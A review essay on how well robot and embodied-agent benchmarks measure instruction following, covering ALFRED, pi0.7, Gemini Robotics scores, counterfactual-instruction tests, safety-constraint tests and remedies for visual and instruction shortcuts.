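Most published scores for embodied agents measure how often an agent completes the task it was given. Few of the tests vary the reason for the request, so the scores are only indirect evidence about whether the agent understands that reason. They do show how many different instructions an agent can carry out, and how reliably. This matters for adaptation because a robot that can't put a bowl in a drawer can't adapt when its owner decides she wants the bowl kept there.

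### Household tasks in simulated rooms

ALFRED, which Shridhar and colleagues released in 2020, is the best-known test of written household instructions. An agent in a simulated room receives a goal, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, along with written steps. It chooses from a short list of actions (go forward, turn, pick up, open) and marks the target object in the camera image. An episode succeeds if every relevant object ends up in the required place and state. A separate score gives partial credit for the goal conditions the agent met.

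The same simulated room can host many tasks, so an agent needs the instruction to know which one to do, but it may need only a few of the words. A program called Prompter did very well on ALFRED by making its plan at the start and never revising it. In *Situated Instruction Following*, Min, Puig and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which a language model fills in the blanks of a template, such as which object to pick up and which surface to put it on. If the owner of the kitchen robot said "put the bowl in the drawer, because it's plastic and I'm about to light the stove", such a program would need only "bowl" and "drawer" to succeed, and could ignore the reason.

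In TEACh, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) replaced written instructions with conversation. They recorded pairs of people doing chores in a simulated house. One person, the Commander, knew the task, and the other, the Follower, controlled the simulated body and could ask questions. In one standard version of the test, an agent reads the conversation up to some point and has to make the changes that the human Follower made next. The dialogues contain corrections and clarifications, which ALFRED lacks, but the agent only reads them and can't ask the Commander anything.

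EmbodiedBench, from 2025, is broader, with four simulated environments: two for planning household tasks in high-level steps, and two for navigation and detailed control of a robot arm. It groups many of its tasks by the ability they require, such as common sense, following complicated instructions or keeping track of a long job. This makes it easier to tell whether an agent failed because it misread the request or because it couldn't move the arm accurately, which can't be determined from a single success rate.

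### Requests that depend on what the speaker is doing

People often leave out the part of a request that the listener can work out. Min and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a cup. She probably means the dirty cup in the living room if she is pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, but a clean one if she is standing at the bathroom sink. The listener picks the right cup by working out what she wants it for, so in this case understanding the instruction depends on understanding the reason for it.

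The tasks they built are simpler than that example. A simulated robot first explores a house. Some objects then move while it isn't looking, and it receives an instruction with a hint. In one group of tasks, a person has moved the object the robot needs and mentions roughly where she took it. In a second group, the robot must bring an object to a person who is walking away and has said only what she is about to do, such as wash her face. If the house has two bathrooms, the robot should watch which one she heads for. In a third group, used for comparison, neither the object nor its destination moves.

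The robot succeeds if it delivers the object to the right place or person within 600 time steps. When only one destination is plausible, it fails if it has to follow the person for more than 50 steps, because a robot that follows people unnecessarily isn't very useful. The main score multiplies each success by L* / max(L, L*), where L is the length of the robot's path and L* is the length of the path a robot with a perfect plan would take. A success therefore counts as half if the robot's path is twice as long as necessary.

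In 2024 the better of two agents, built around GPT-4o, scored 81 out of 100 on the comparison tasks in unfamiliar houses. It scored 52 when the object had moved and 38 when the person was moving. In these runs, the simulator identified and gripped objects for the agent. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

On the tasks with a moving person, this agent succeeded 75% of the time when her destination was ambiguous and only 15% of the time when it was clear. It usually decided that it lacked evidence and followed her, even when she could be going to only one place. Much of the 75% could therefore come from a habit of following people whether or not there is a reason to, rather than from skill in resolving ambiguity. However, the agent often stopped following too soon in ambiguous cases.

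Min and colleagues also measured failures unrelated to reasoning. They gave an agent perfect plans but made it recognise objects with a trained vision model and handle them by simple rules. Its success rate fell from 100% to 49% on the comparison tasks, and from 99% to 63% on those with a moving person. A low score on an embodied benchmark is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding.

### How π0.7 learns from more detailed prompts

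Companies that build robots mostly publish results from their own tests on real hardware. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026 with an unusually detailed account of how it follows language. Ai and colleagues trained it on prompts with text fields for subtask, speed, quality and mistakes. The prompts can also include pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

The labels for speed and quality let the developers use recordings that they would otherwise have to throw away. π0.7's training data include clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models. A policy that imitated all of these equally would mix good technique with bad. So people graded the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes, and the prompt includes these labels during training. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no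 mistakes. In an experiment on folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved the policy trained with the labels but could make the policy trained without the labels worse.

The pictures, called subgoal images, come from a separate model based on an image generator. It takes the current camera views and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", and generates what the cameras should see when the subtask is finished. The robot receives new pictures whenever the subtask changes, and otherwise about every four seconds. A quarter of the training examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those omit the text of the subtask. Ai and colleagues also left out other parts of the prompt at random, so that the policy could work with whatever combination it received.

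Subgoal images make it harder to say which part of the robot is following the words. If the instruction is to put a plate in the fridge, the image generator produces a picture of the plate in the fridge, and the VLA may then just move the arm until the scene matches. The robot as a whole has responded to the instruction, but its VLA may have made little use of the language. A planner and a VLA divide the work in a similar way, except that the planner gives the VLA a sentence instead of a picture.

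### Unfamiliar homes and reversed habits

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robot three to six instructions in sequence, in rooms messy enough that it could have done many other things. They measured the percentage of instructions it followed correctly and report a high overall success rate, well above those of the company's two previous models, π0.5 and π0.6. Across all their experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

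They also tried unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" or a request for the object one would use to eat soup. All three models could follow plain instructions like "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was clearly better at the unusual ones, and subgoal images improved its performance further. To find the spoon from its use, a robot has to connect an object with a purpose, but it needs the purpose only to identify the object. MARCO, the route-following program from 2006, similarly used a stated purpose mainly to decide when to stop turning. The test doesn't show whether the robot would bring a mug if there were no spoon.

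Two further tests check for visual shortcuts by giving the robot instructions that go against its training. In Ai and colleagues' data, clearing a table ("bussing" it) means putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. For the test, they told the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. The robot earned a point for each of the twelve objects it placed as instructed. A policy that sorted as it had been trained to would score 0, and one that sorted at random would average 6, so a score near 6 would not be evidence that the robot had understood the instruction.

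In the other test, the developers asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge. They had recordings of robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but had collected none of the reverse. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both tests, although it needed subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task. Ai and colleagues attribute the help these images gave to the image generator's training on web images, which lets it produce images of steps that the robot recordings don't show. The scoring for this task is less strict than for the dishes. Four of the six points are for opening and closing doors, which the familiar task also requires, so a robot could earn most of the credit without moving the food in the right direction.

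These two tests are the paper's best evidence that instructions affect what π0.7 does, because they tell it to act against its habit. They are not evidence that it understands reasons. People clear tables so that they can wash and reuse the dishes, and throwing the dishes away defeats that purpose. A person told to do this would probably ask whether the speaker meant it. The robot earned points for following the instruction even though the usual reasons counted against it.

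### Coaching a robot to use an air fryer

π0.7's most discussed result involves an air fryer, an appliance for which its developers had collected no demonstrations of the task they set. They first told the robot to load a sweet potato into it. In Ai and colleagues' account on the company's website, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task but didn't finish. A person then coached it with one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and it did much better. The earlier models received the same kind of coaching and did very poorly, which suggests that a robot has to be good at following instructions before anyone can teach it this way.

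The developers then used the coaching sessions as training data. They fine-tuned a high-level policy to produce the next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. When this policy replaced the coach, the robot performed roughly as well as before. Ai and colleagues repeated the procedure on five tasks without recording any new movements by remote control, so the robot learned the new routines entirely from verbal instructions.

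The high-level policy learned a sequence of steps. The coach knew that the basket has to be open before the potato can go in, but the instructions didn't include that reason. A tester could check whether the policy had learned it anyway by starting with the basket already open, or by giving the robot a fryer that loads from the top. If the policy still gave the command to open the basket, it would be repeating the coach's steps.

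It is also uncertain how new the task was. After a long search of the training data, the developers found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus video of a different robot arm in the public dataset DROID. They consider these quite different from what π0.7 did and conclude that it combined skills from several sources. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, arguing that the arm in the DROID video opens the fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar in structure to loading a potato.

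Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, they can't say definitively which tasks are new. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since a user benefits just as much from a robot that recombines familiar skills. That is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether to buy the robot, but it is less helpful for judging what the robot understands, since success on a familiar task may be only memory. This objection applies less to the coaching result than to the unaided attempt, because the earlier models failed with the same coaching, although π0.7 also had more varied training data than those models.

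### Google's scores for its Gemini robots

Google DeepMind reports separate results for its VLAs and its planners. Its paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the VLA of that name a progress score of 0.83 on tasks like those in its training, 0.76 on instruction generalization, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when it had to adapt its movements. A progress score gives credit for partly completed tasks, so 0.76 doesn't mean that the robot finished 76% of them.

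A good score for instruction generalization may also be weaker evidence of instruction following than the name suggests. The 2025 paper on the first Gemini Robotics model used this category for paraphrases, spelling mistakes, other languages and instructions with more or less detail. A robot should do the same thing whether its owner says "put the bowl in the drawer" or "the bowl goes in the drawer". But a policy that ignored the words and always headed for the drawer would pass that test. If the test for version 1.5 followed the same design, the 0.76 shows that unfamiliar wording rarely disrupted the robot's performance. The testers would also have to request a different task in the same scene to show that the wording guided the robot.

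Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and published its success rates by physical skill. Utomo (2026) copied them from Google's charts into *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post. The model succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place tasks with a two-armed robot, and in 45.7% of attempts to pick things up from the floor with a humanoid. With the same five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. These rates mostly measure dexterity. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises that users can redirect the robot in everyday language, but it gives no success rate for this.

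Google also tested how well the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs whatever carries out its instructions. Hansen and Xu compared it with its predecessor, ER 1.6, in directing a real robot's VLA, a simulated robot's VLA and a person operating a robot by remote control. By Utomo's transcription, ER 2 scored 60.0% with the real VLA, 42.9% with the simulated one and 74.0% with the person. Utomo attributes the 14-point gap between the person and the real VLA to people's ability to fill in what an instruction leaves out and recover from a bad grip. The scores don't show how much each ability contributes, and only the first involves using the reasons behind an instruction, because the person has to guess its purpose. Recovering from a bad grip is a matter of skill with the controls.

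### Tests of safety instructions

The planners score highest on tests where the instruction limits what the robot may do. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe the task as deciding which objects a robot can safely handle under rules such as "don't handle liquids" or a ban on lifting anything heavier than 20 kg. The model answers in text, by pointing at objects in a picture or by drawing boxes around them, and no robot moves. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 97.9%, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6, which Google had released only in April. Two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.9% and 91.4%, so a model doesn't need special training for robotics to do well.

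*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google test of this kind. It had 164 pictures, each paired with a limit. One limit allowed each arm to carry up to 10 kg, required both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and ruled out heavier objects. The model had to estimate the objects' weights from their appearance and point to those it could lift. In September 2025, the leading models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. If the 2026 test is similarly difficult, models improved greatly in under a year.

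This is closer to a test of understanding than most of the others, because the rule doesn't name the forbidden objects. One of the limits includes its reason, which is that the robot has a simple clamp and can't lift things that would rotate out of its grip because their weight is off-centre. To comply, a model has to work out which objects that reason applies to. But Jindal and colleagues counted a violation only if the model pointed at a forbidden object, so a model that pointed at nothing would have no violations. To rule out general caution, a tester would also have to count the permitted objects that the model didn't point at.

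Another part of their study tests identifying a danger separately from judging how an action would affect it. Given written scenes based on hospital injury reports, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top score was 74% when the models had to classify a proposed action as removing, reducing or increasing the risk. A planner might correctly predict that a plastic bowl will melt on a hot stove and still be wrong about whether moving it to the back burner would help.

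Google has since extended its tests from pictures to behaviour. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed the work only once the area was clear. The resumption suggests more than freezing at the sight of a person, since a robot that only froze might not have restarted. But the person was a visible cue, and a simple rule about distance would produce the same behaviour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, another benchmark, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Despite the high scores, Google DeepMind prohibits customers from using ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport.

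### Whether broader training data is enough

A robot with only a few fixed habits would be unlikely to do well across hundreds of instructions. But one that relies on the scene much of the time still could, since some policies keep a high benchmark score even after researchers delete the instruction. A typical ALFRED or Gemini test also uses one instruction for the whole episode. π0.7's longer scenarios give several in a row, but these lead towards a single goal, so later instructions continue earlier ones rather than cancel them. Once the fryer is open and the potato is in the gripper, the next step is fairly obvious even without a coach's instruction.

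Developers also choose the tasks, the scoring and the results they publish. These choices can matter a lot, since either of the two light-bulb figures would be misleading alone. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Ai and colleagues did choose some tests that were hard for their own model. They also kept recordings from their generalization tests out of its training data. But outsiders can't easily check how close the remaining tasks are to that data.

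The developers address the problem of visual shortcuts by training on broader data. Ai and colleagues argue that a robot generalizes when it learns from many tasks, robots and homes, if the prompts are detailed enough to distinguish one way of acting from another. The bound that Lian and colleagues derived supports this argument, as long as the data include different tasks in the same scene.

To test the value of variety, they also trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the varied tasks did substantially worse at short, unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that variety helps a robot do new things, but weaker evidence that it makes the robot pay more attention to instructions, because the policy might have learned more skills while still relying on the scene just as much.

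Recordings from many homes also do little to teach a robot to follow the words of an instruction if every kitchen shows the same task. Even π0.7's large dataset showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave but never back, so its developers could use the reverse as a test. They closed that gap partly with an image generator, but an owner has no list of the other gaps.

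## Tests that remove or change the instruction while the scene stays the same

One way to test whether a robot uses its instructions is to remove them. In January 2026, Lian and colleagues trained a model on camera images alone, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a collection of simulated kitchens. The same model trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8%, so the instructions added about three percentage points.

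They repeated the experiment on LIBERO. A month later, Fang and colleagues tried a variant in which they took policies trained with instructions and left the instruction blank during the test. This measures what a particular policy does when it has only the scene to go on, whereas training without instructions measures how much the scenes reveal about the tasks. The table shows success rates in percent for Lian and colleagues' model (QwenGR00T), OpenVLA-OFT (OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning recipe), and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5.

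| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| QwenGR00T | absent from training and test | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | blank at test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | blank at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
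| π0 | given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0 | blank at test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. But both fell to about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. A robot would score 10% there if it always performed one of the ten tasks perfectly but couldn't tell which one the user wanted.

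With a blank instruction, these policies still score high on the other suites, but their scores collapse on Goal. The high scores show that a blank instruction doesn't in itself break the policies, so they can't be failing on Goal merely because the input is blank. Goal is the suite where the scene doesn't identify the task, so the policies must have been relying on the scene to identify the task in the other suites.

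π0 is different. It averaged only 18.5% without instructions, which might suggest that it listens to them. However, its 3.4% on Goal is well below what a robot would get by guessing, so the blank may simply have disrupted it.

A policy might also handle a blank instruction as a special case, since robots don't normally receive one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence. π0.5 then scored 66.4% on Spatial, 64.9% on Object, 78.6% on Long and 11.7% on Goal, similar to its scores with a blank instruction. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, it scored 99.0% on Spatial, compared with 98.8% with the correct instruction.

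Training does little to discourage models from ignoring the instruction. *APT* (2026) proves that doing so raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Lian and colleagues looked for the same effect in two large collections of real recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. Their image-only model reached a loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. They call these losses comparable, but the image-only loss is over 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions did matter in that data. The image-only model almost never succeeded in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

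### Asking for something else in the same scene

A counterfactual instruction is a feasible instruction for a familiar scene that differs from the one the agent was trained to carry out there. It is a harder test than a blank, because the robot now has something definite to do and can be caught doing something else. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such instructions, LIBERO-CF, on LIBERO's existing scenes. It has four suites:

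- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in the original task.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) gives instructions with several steps and new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared during fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues ran each task 50 times and scored it on grounding, meaning that the gripper touched the object the instruction named, and on success, meaning that the robot finished the task. A robot that picks up the right jug and drops it still gets credit for grounding, so a low grounding score is better evidence than a low success score that the instruction failed to direct the robot. The researchers also recorded how often the robot touched the old target or completed the old task.

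π0.5 touched the newly requested object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the old task, which nobody had asked for, in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. If these policies had merely found the new tasks difficult, they would have fumbled or stalled. In most trials they instead did the wrong job well.

For CF-Spatial, Fang and colleagues also removed the old target object from the scene and repeated the instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average over three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. So the policies could often do the new task, but the sight of the old object had been drawing them away from it. With the object gone, they still failed 60% of the time on average.

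π0 did poorly too. It depended far less on vision alone than π0.5, yet it completed only 9.6% of the new tasks and 45.0% of the old ones. A policy whose behaviour falls apart without words doesn't necessarily use the words correctly.

Jiang and colleagues found the same preference for the old target in newer models, including two world-action models, the type GR00T 2 belongs to. In LIBERO-Object, they asked four models for a different object that was visible, reachable and in the training data. The models went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots in six scenes, π0.5 completed the old task in 74.2% of trials and the new one in 5.8%. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

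In a simple real-robot test with three identical white cups in a row, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 recordings of a robot picking up the middle cup and one recording each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one, and in seven when asked for the right. In another test, they trained the robot to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana too. The robot received the whole request at the start, so these tests don't cover instructions that change midway.

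### How a habit can outweigh a clear request

Fang and colleagues explain these failures with the same form of Bayes' rule that Lian and colleagues use. The divisor, P(l | o), is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one comes out ahead, so the rule shortens to

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor is the robot's habit in this scene, and the second measures how well the instruction fits the movement.

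Suppose the kitchen robot has nearly always put the bowl on the stove, so from habit alone the stove has a probability of 0.95 and the drawer 0.05. The owner asks for the drawer. The robot understands language only weakly, so the fit between her words and the movement is 0.6 for the drawer and 0.2 for the stove. Multiplying gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the drawer and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the stove. Dividing each by their sum, 0.22, gives a probability of 14% for the drawer and 86% for the stove.

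Her request almost triples the chance that the robot puts the bowl in the drawer, but the robot will still usually put it on the stove. The words would have to favour the drawer by more than 19 to 1 to overcome the habit, and they favour it by only 3 to 1. If someone covers the stove and the two habits become equal, at 0.5 each, the same weak grasp of language gives the drawer a 75% chance. This is roughly what happened when Fang and colleagues removed the old target.

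The equation is a way of thinking about a VLA's behaviour rather than a description of how it works, since a VLA doesn't compute these two factors separately. It does explain how a policy can be sensitive to language and still fail to follow instructions.

### Amplifying the effect of the words

If the words push in the right direction but not hard enough, a developer can try to amplify the push. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), Fang and colleagues' remedy, does this while the robot is running. It predicts the next movements twice, with the instruction (a_cond) and without it (a_uncond), and then exaggerates the difference:

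a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. If a robot's gripper can move only sideways, with the stove to its right and the drawer 20 cm to its left, it might move 16 cm to the right without an instruction and 4 cm to the right, still towards the stove, when told to use the drawer. The instruction shifts the movement 12 cm to the left, and ω multiplies that shift. With ω = 1.5, the shift is 18 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the left. With ω = 3 it moves 20 cm to the left, exactly to the drawer, and with ω = 4 it moves 32 cm, well past the drawer. Fang and colleagues likewise found that too large a value makes the robot clumsy. They used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

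The simplest version of CAG gets a_uncond by blanking the instruction, and needs no further training. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's grounding from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second version uses a separate model trained only on images, and reached 46.3% grounding and 21.7% success. Completion of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. On real robots, the second version raised grounding by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2. Despite these gains, a success rate of about one in five on LIBERO-CF is still too low for practical use.

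LangForce, the method Lian and colleagues proposed, changes the training instead. It adds 64 trainable tokens to the language model and passes only these on to the part that produces movements. In this kind of language model, a token can draw only on what comes before it. If the 64 tokens come before the instruction, the prediction depends on the image alone, and if they come after it, the prediction depends on both. Lian and colleagues want training to increase the difference

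log π(a | o, l) − log p(a | o) = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o),

which measures how much better one can identify the instruction by seeing the movement as well as the scene. In practice they approximate it with the language model's own predictions of the instruction.

LangForce raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. When a real robot was asked to pick up a block of a colour it hadn't been trained on, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30. LangForce can't help, though, if every recording of a scene carries the same instruction.

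### Where the scene takes over inside the network

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could accurately identify the requested object even though the robot usually picked up another one, so the new request isn't lost early in the network when the robot goes for the old target. But the finding doesn't explain what goes wrong, because a classifier can pick out information that the policy itself never uses.

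In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then tested each instruction with the camera at the other task's angle, so a policy could follow the words or the angle, but not both. When the two angles differed most, π0 and π0.5 followed the angle in 99% and 100% of trials, respectively.

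To see how this happens, they compared the network's state h in a crossed trial with two typical states from training: c_task, for the task that the words request, and c_cue, for the task that goes with the camera angle. Their measure, the action margin, is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

This measure equals −1 if the state exactly matches the one for the requested task and +1 if it exactly matches the one for the angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setting, the measure closely tracked how often the robot took the shortcut.

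They then used attention knockout. Attention lets one token take in information from others. In one layer at a time, they stopped the action tokens from attending to the image, or to the words, and checked how the margin changed. Blocking the image in early layers moved the state away from the shortcut, so the image must have been pushing it there. In SmolVLA, a small open model, the words moved the state back towards the requested task in later layers. In models prone to shortcuts, such as π0, the words had a weak effect or moved the state away from the requested task.

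The proposed remedy, task scrubbing, makes the image a less convenient clue to the task. During training, an extra classifier learns to guess the task from the visual features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make guessing harder. The visual clues keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the more stable guide to what the robot should do. A fresh classifier could still identify the task from the image after training, so task scrubbing doesn't erase the clues.

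With task scrubbing, π0's success in crossed trials rose from 0% to 48%, and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. Its success in the familiar combinations barely changed. π0.5's average success in crossed trials rose only from 0% to 28%. One of its three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and its success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot, a SmolVLA variant with a different backbone had followed the colour of a cup and a towel in the background in every crossed trial. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every one. All of these experiments involved only two tasks, so we don't yet know whether the method works for a robot with hundreds.

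In the same work, models trained on identical recordings behaved very differently. SmolVLA took no shortcuts, but a version of it with a stronger image-and-text backbone took many, so the data isn't the only cause of shortcuts. Avoiding them also wasn't enough to succeed, as SmolVLA still completed only 10% of the crossed tasks before scrubbing.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising attention to the image. According to the group's internal measure, this made the words dominate in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

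### When the instruction calls up a memorized movement

A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by relying on the instruction and ignoring the scene. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same, five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

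To test whether the scene was again determining the movement, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model still went to the location for the scene's usual task. The three models from Physical Intelligence mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else. The new instruction had changed their movement, but only by selecting another memorized destination, which Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut. This may explain why π0 did so badly on LIBERO-CF even though it depended little on vision alone.

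It also makes the results of earlier tests harder to interpret. A robot that picks up the wrong object may be repeating the scene's usual task, or it may be reaching for a spot where the right object used to be. If both would lead it to the same place, researchers can't tell from the test which explanation is correct.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in a coffee-making task with two options, GR00T N1.6 chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction used words like "top" and "bottom", but 5% of the time when it used colours. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was clearly responding to the colour words, but "red" had become a signal to move down, wherever the red object was.

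In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what π0.5 does when it fails a task. In 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions, 69% of its movements matched something from training, whether the original task, another familiar task, or a mixture. Another 4% were incoherent. When they moved a target by 10 cm, the robot adjusted. When they both swapped and shifted two objects, it followed whichever object now occupied the usual place in all nine trials, so vision still guided the hand but did not determine which object it chose.

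Such a robot would look obedient in a test like LIBERO-Goal, where the objects are where they were in training and a different instruction should produce a different movement. But it responds to words more like a person reacting to the sudden noise in Anscombe's example than like someone taking a request into account. If the owner moves her bowls to a different drawer, the robot will still go to the old one when given the instruction.

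Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 often has the information it needs, because its attention from an object's name to the image follows the object when it moves. They identified two routes from the words to the movement. In one, the image tokens attend to the object's name and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens, which connects the name to what the camera shows. In the other, the action tokens attend to the words directly. Under a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so that route is barely needed there and causes errors when the object has moved.

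This exposes a weakness in CAG. Removing the instruction removes both routes at once, so exaggerating the difference also exaggerates the pull towards the memorized place. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the version of CAG without extra training reduced correct reaches for a can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. CAG also lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, although Fang and colleagues found no such drop on familiar tasks when they tested the other version on real robots.

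Zhang and colleagues' own method amplifies the route through the image and subtracts the direct one. It raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% when objects in LIBERO-Object were in swapped positions, and lowered it by only 1.5 percentage points on the original tasks. It didn't improve results for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model hadn't properly connected with its appearance.

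### Whether narrow training data is to blame

Defenders of VLAs can object that most of these tests are unfair, because the researchers fine-tuned general-purpose models on a few tasks in a few scenes and then criticized them for learning only those tasks and scenes.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this in *Breaking Lock-In*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 recordings of a single instruction, such as stacking a blue block on a green one, and then asked for the reverse. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot repeated the trained task. When they limited how far the visual encoder moved from its original state, and steered the robot by contrasting the new instruction with the trained one, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The general model's knowledge had therefore survived the narrow fine-tuning but become hard to use. Fang and colleagues added only two recordings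 of each neglected task, and their robots' success at putting a cup in a basket rose from 0 to 8 out of 10.

But large datasets have the same problem. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of coke, a task from a different part of the collection. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a version of π0.5 trained on many more recordings followed new instructions about blocks and food in 18 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 11 of 20 when asked for the left cup instead of the right, and in none when asked to open the door that had a picture of an apple on it instead of a banana.

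A more precise version of the objection is that the fault lies with scenes that allow only one task. To avoid this problem, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, trained policies on 75 tasks that share six starting scenes. The initial image therefore leaves 3.8 bits of uncertainty about the task on average, compared with 0.9 across the four LIBERO suites. The policies learned to use the words. On tasks involving spatial relations, π0.5 chose the right targets 99.1% of the time with instructions and 16.0% without.

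But when the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, its score fell to 45.5%, and π0's fell from 98.2% to 0%. When the instructions combined familiar words in new ways, π0.5 scored 58.0%. Making the scene ambiguous had stopped the policies from ignoring the words, but they could still memorize which movement went with which sentence.

Other remedies didn't close the gap. LangForce did no better than the model it was built on, and a close relative of CAG made π0.5 worse even on familiar tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because a policy without instructions can only guess in an ambiguous scene, so the difference that guidance amplifies is mostly noise. A better backbone didn't help either. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in one of the scenes, but the robot built on it chose the right targets only 6.3% of the time once the objects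 had moved.

Guo and colleagues didn't vary the layouts during training, and they accept that broader data might help. Ai and colleagues report that broader data did help π0.7, a model none of these studies tested. The kind of variety matters. When Chen and colleagues increased their training data from a quarter of LIBERO's recordings to all of them, success on changed tasks and swapped objects stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the originals. The extra recordings repeated the same movements for the same instructions.

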